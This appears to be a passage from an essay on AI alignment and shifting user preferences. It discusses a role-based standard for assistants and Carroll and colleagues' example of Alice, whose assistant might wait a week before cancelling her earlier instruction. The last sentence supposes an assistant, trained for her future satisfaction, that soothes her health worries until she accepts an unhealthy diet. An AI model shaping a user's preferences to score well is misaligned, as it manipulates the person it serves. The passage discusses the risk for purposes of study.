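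*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and two others, rejects preferences as the target altogether. It argues that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant might listen to the woman on Sunday, mention once that things may look different tomorrow, and suggest waiting before she sends anything. That standard could stay the same whatever the user's mood, while the assistant's tone varied. It would also stop a lasting change in one user from overriding the assistant's duties to other people. But people may disagree about how a good assistant should treat someone who is upset, so whoever negotiates the standard would have to make that difficult judgement.

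A waiting period could combine some of these positions. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant could adapt its tone to her mood immediately but wait a week before cancelling her earlier instruction. A craving or a bad evening would usually pass in that time, though a real change of mind would take effect a week late. This would work only if the assistant had no incentive to change her mind during the week. In another version, training for Alice's future satisfaction teaches the assistant to soothe her worries about her health, and she ends up truly satisfied with her unhealthy diet.
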